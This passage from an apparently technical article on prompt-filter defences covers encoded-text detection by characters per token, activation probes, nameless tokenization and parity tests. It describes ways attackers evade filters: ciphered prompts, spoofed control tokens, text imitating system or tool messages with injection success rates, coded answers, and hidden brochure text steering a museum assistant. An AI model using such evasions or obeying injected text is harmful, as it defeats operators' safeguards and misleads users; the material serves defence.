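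### Counting characters per token

An application can also detect unusual text without comparing two versions. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a tokenizer as the detector. Encoded text contains few of the common strings that have their own tokens, so a byte-pair encoding tokenizer breaks it into short pieces. The method divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags a prompt if the result is below a threshold.

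For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters each. After a simple cipher replaces the letters, the same passage takes 294 tokens, an average of 2.1 characters each. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token. The calculation takes almost no extra computation if the application has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

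Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, collected nearly 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways. The method distinguished ordinary from encoded text with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy, using the best threshold for each of four tokenizers. Five-sixths of the test set was encoded, so flagging everything would have scored 83%, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

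They don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other results allow an estimate. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings, each tested against the same ordinary prompts. Because the error rate was the same for all four, the errors almost certainly came from the ordinary prompts. Those prompts make up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means the method flagged about 0.8% of them.

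| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy for most encodings | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 1.2% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.8% would mean about 8,000 false alarms per million ordinary English prompts. The rate could be higher in practice, because Zychlinski and Kainan don't describe a separate set of prompts for testing the thresholds.

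Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also average few characters per token, so the method misclassifies them as encoded text. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's older tokenizer, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese character. When software decodes those tokens one at a time, each fragment produces at least one character, so the output has more characters than the original text. The application can use this surplus to identify the script and exempt it from the threshold. They didn't test encoded text in those scripts, so it is unknown how much of it the exemption lets through.

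A short encoded passage in a long English prompt barely changes the average. To find it, the method can slide a short window, for example five tokens, along the prompt and test each position. A 300-token prompt has 296 such windows. If one ordinary window in 1,000 fell below the threshold and the windows were independent, about a quarter of ordinary prompts that long would contain at least one. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but booking references and web addresses could easily cause false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the window with an example but don't give its error rate.

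AWS deliberately lets encoded input through Bedrock Guardrails by default. It advises operators to let the model interpret the input and then filter the answer. One reason is that people can nest encodings or mix them with ordinary sentences, so decoding every variation would take a lot of computing. Another is that product codes, technical documents and program code naturally contain strings that look encoded. Operators who can't accept this risk can use denied topics to block encoded text in prompts and answers.

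The two approaches suit different deployments. The museum could probably ask for plain language whenever its filter detects encoded text, but a coding assistant that did this would frequently annoy its users.

### Moving the filter closer to the model

In network security, the alternative to rewriting traffic was to have the monitor interpret it the way each computer would. Shankar and Paxson's Active Mapping, presented in 2003, builds a profile of each computer on a network, including how the computer handles ambiguous packets. The monitor then uses the profile to interpret packets sent to that computer. According to the post to the IDS mailing list, the intrusion detection system Snort was taking a similar approach.

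A prompt filter's operator can build a profile of the model path in the same way. It might record that the tokenizer applies NFC, the template trims spaces and nothing removes tag characters. The operator then applies the same steps before running the filter. Like a network profile, this profile becomes wrong when someone changes the software it describes. It also covers only the rewriting, because no profile can list everything a language model understands.

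Training the filter on altered raw text, which helped Mady and colleagues' detector, can narrow that remaining gap. The filter may still fail on alterations that were not in its training data.

The filter can also use the target model's tokenizer. If the application passes the same token numbers to both components, neither can apply a normalizer that the other lacks, and both receive words split in the same places. Changing the filter's tokenizer separately, as Meta did for Prompt Guard 2, doesn't guarantee this. But with a shared tokenizer, the operator has to retrain the filter whenever a new model brings a new tokenizer. Large vocabularies also add many parameters to small filters. With 200,000 tokens and 384 numbers per token, the lookup table alone has 76.8 million parameters.

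The closest a filter can get is to read the target model's own activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes a token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter that does this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

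p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all layers, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging over neighbouring tokens prevents a single odd token from causing an alarm.

The probe works from whatever the model received, after every normalizer, converter and template has run, so preprocessing can't make its input differ from the model's. It also takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

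In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for its first system, though in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison the previous generation flagged only 0.073%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

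Errors overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. This makes the probe useful in a combined check, since a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Used alone, the probe isn't clearly better than the separate classifiers, and it flagged more harmless scientific questions than they did.

These results concern requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues report no test of preprocessing mismatches. The probe's design prevents a differential, but how well the probe handles strangely written text is an open question. The second classifier still needs the right text, because it can lower the combined score of an exchange that the probe flagged. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that rent a closed model over the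 internet don't have.

### Repairing the model path without changing the text

Sometimes the model path mishandles raw text because of a fault the operator can fix directly. Chat templates mark the start and end of each message with control tokens. Developers of open models publish the strings for these tokens, and a tokenizer usually converts them wherever they appear, including inside a user's message. A user who pastes in a server log containing one of these strings could accidentally end their own message halfway through. The filter may receive an ordinary string where the model receives a message boundary. This is a tokenization mismatch, not a preprocessing differential, but it can make the filter's verdict wrong for much the same reason.

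Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked 256 chat tokenizers and found that all of them convert control strings in a user's message. Tokenizer software offers a setting to prevent this, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted control strings with the setting on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has marked as special, and many developers don't mark the ones for tool calls and reasoning.

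Their solution gives user text and the template separate routes to the model:

1. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the table that links control strings to control tokens. The copy can still encode every character but can't produce a control token.
2. It fills the template with placeholders instead of messages, and writes the template's control tokens directly as numbers.
3. It encodes the remaining template text and the users' messages with the copied tokenizer, then puts everything together in order.

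Encoding a user's text never produces a control token, whatever the text contains. This guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing suspicious strings, and every character of the message still reaches the model.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 16,415 control strings altered in letter case, spacing or Unicode form. They also gave five models tasks involving text that contained control strings, such as copying the text exactly or counting the strings. The table compares their method with filters that delete or replace the strings.

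| Treatment of user text | Altered strings that produced a control token | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 8.5% |
| Standard setting | 5.1% | Not tested |
| Delete control strings | 0% | 2.2% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 0% | 23.0% |
| Replace with look-alike characters | 0% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 0% | 59.9% |

The string filters stopped control tokens just as well in this test, but they lost the content the tasks were about. Every task involved control strings, so the test overstates how often this loss matters. On ordinary prompts, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method, and accuracy was almost unchanged (88.9% against 89.1%).

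Preventing control tokens doesn't stop a model from following text that only looks like a boundary. When user text imitated a tool's output, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of injected instructions from 33.1% to 7.4%. When the text imitated a system message, which carries the operator's instructions, the method raised the rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues explain that the imitation then stays inside the user's live message, where models may be more likely to follow it. The method therefore fixes one specific fault and doesn't replace a filter.

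### Parity tests

All these designs depend on assumptions about what each component receives. A parity test checks these assumptions by running the same inputs through the filter path and the model path. On each path, the tester records the string after any built-in normalizer has run and just before the tokenizer splits it, then reports the first code point where the two strings differ. For a dual-view check, the tester confirms that one of the two versions matches m(x).

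Juan, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) built idsprobe, a comparable tool for network monitors. It takes one recording of network traffic and generates variants with different kinds of ambiguity, which a tester can give to the monitor as files or replay over a real network. A prompt tester could similarly turn "Is there a café near the office?" into versions with an accent stored as a separate character, a ligature, full-width letters or HTML codes. Running these through both the live deployment and a test copy would reveal preprocessing steps that exist in only one of them.

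A program that tests 10,000 short strings per second can check each of Unicode's roughly 1.1 million usable code points, placed between two letters, in under two minutes. Testing all pairs would take almost four years, so testers have to rely on samples for longer text. If 10,000 prompts chosen at random from ordinary traffic show no difference, the true share of differing prompts in that traffic is probably below 0.03%. This estimate does not apply to prompts designed to cause a difference.

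Some differences are intentional, such as lower-casing on the filter's side. The tester should list these and have the test fail on any others. The test should run again after every change to the filter, tokenizer, inference engine or template. Operators of closed models can't record m(x), but the number of tokens the provider bills may give some indication of it. If both spellings of "café" are always billed as the same number of tokens, the provider may be normalizing them.

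### Filtering the answer

A filter on the model's answer works even if the input filter received the wrong text. If a hidden question about polishing silver reaches the model, the answer will probably mention polishing, and the output filter can block it. This is why AWS is willing to let encoded prompts through. It says output filtering catches harmful content however the user encoded the prompt, but gives no detection rates.

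The answer may be hard to read. A user can ask the model to reply in code, so AWS adds a filter that looks for such requests. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers read the answer together with the prompt, which helps when the answer makes sense only in context. Human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this design, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate input and output filters. That is about half the rate, though with only two cases the true ratio is uncertain. The joint design cost 50% more to run.

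An application may also change the model's output after the filter has checked it, for example by converting it to a web page, joining its parts or removing formatting. The user then sees text that the filter didn't check, so the output filter should run after those steps. For an agent, the filter has to check each action before the agent carries it out, because blocking the final message won't undo earlier actions, such as sending an email.

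An output filter can't detect some harms because nothing in the answer reveals them. If a supplier's brochure contains hidden text instructing the museum's assistant to recommend that supplier, the recommendation may be polite, well argued and free of forbidden words.
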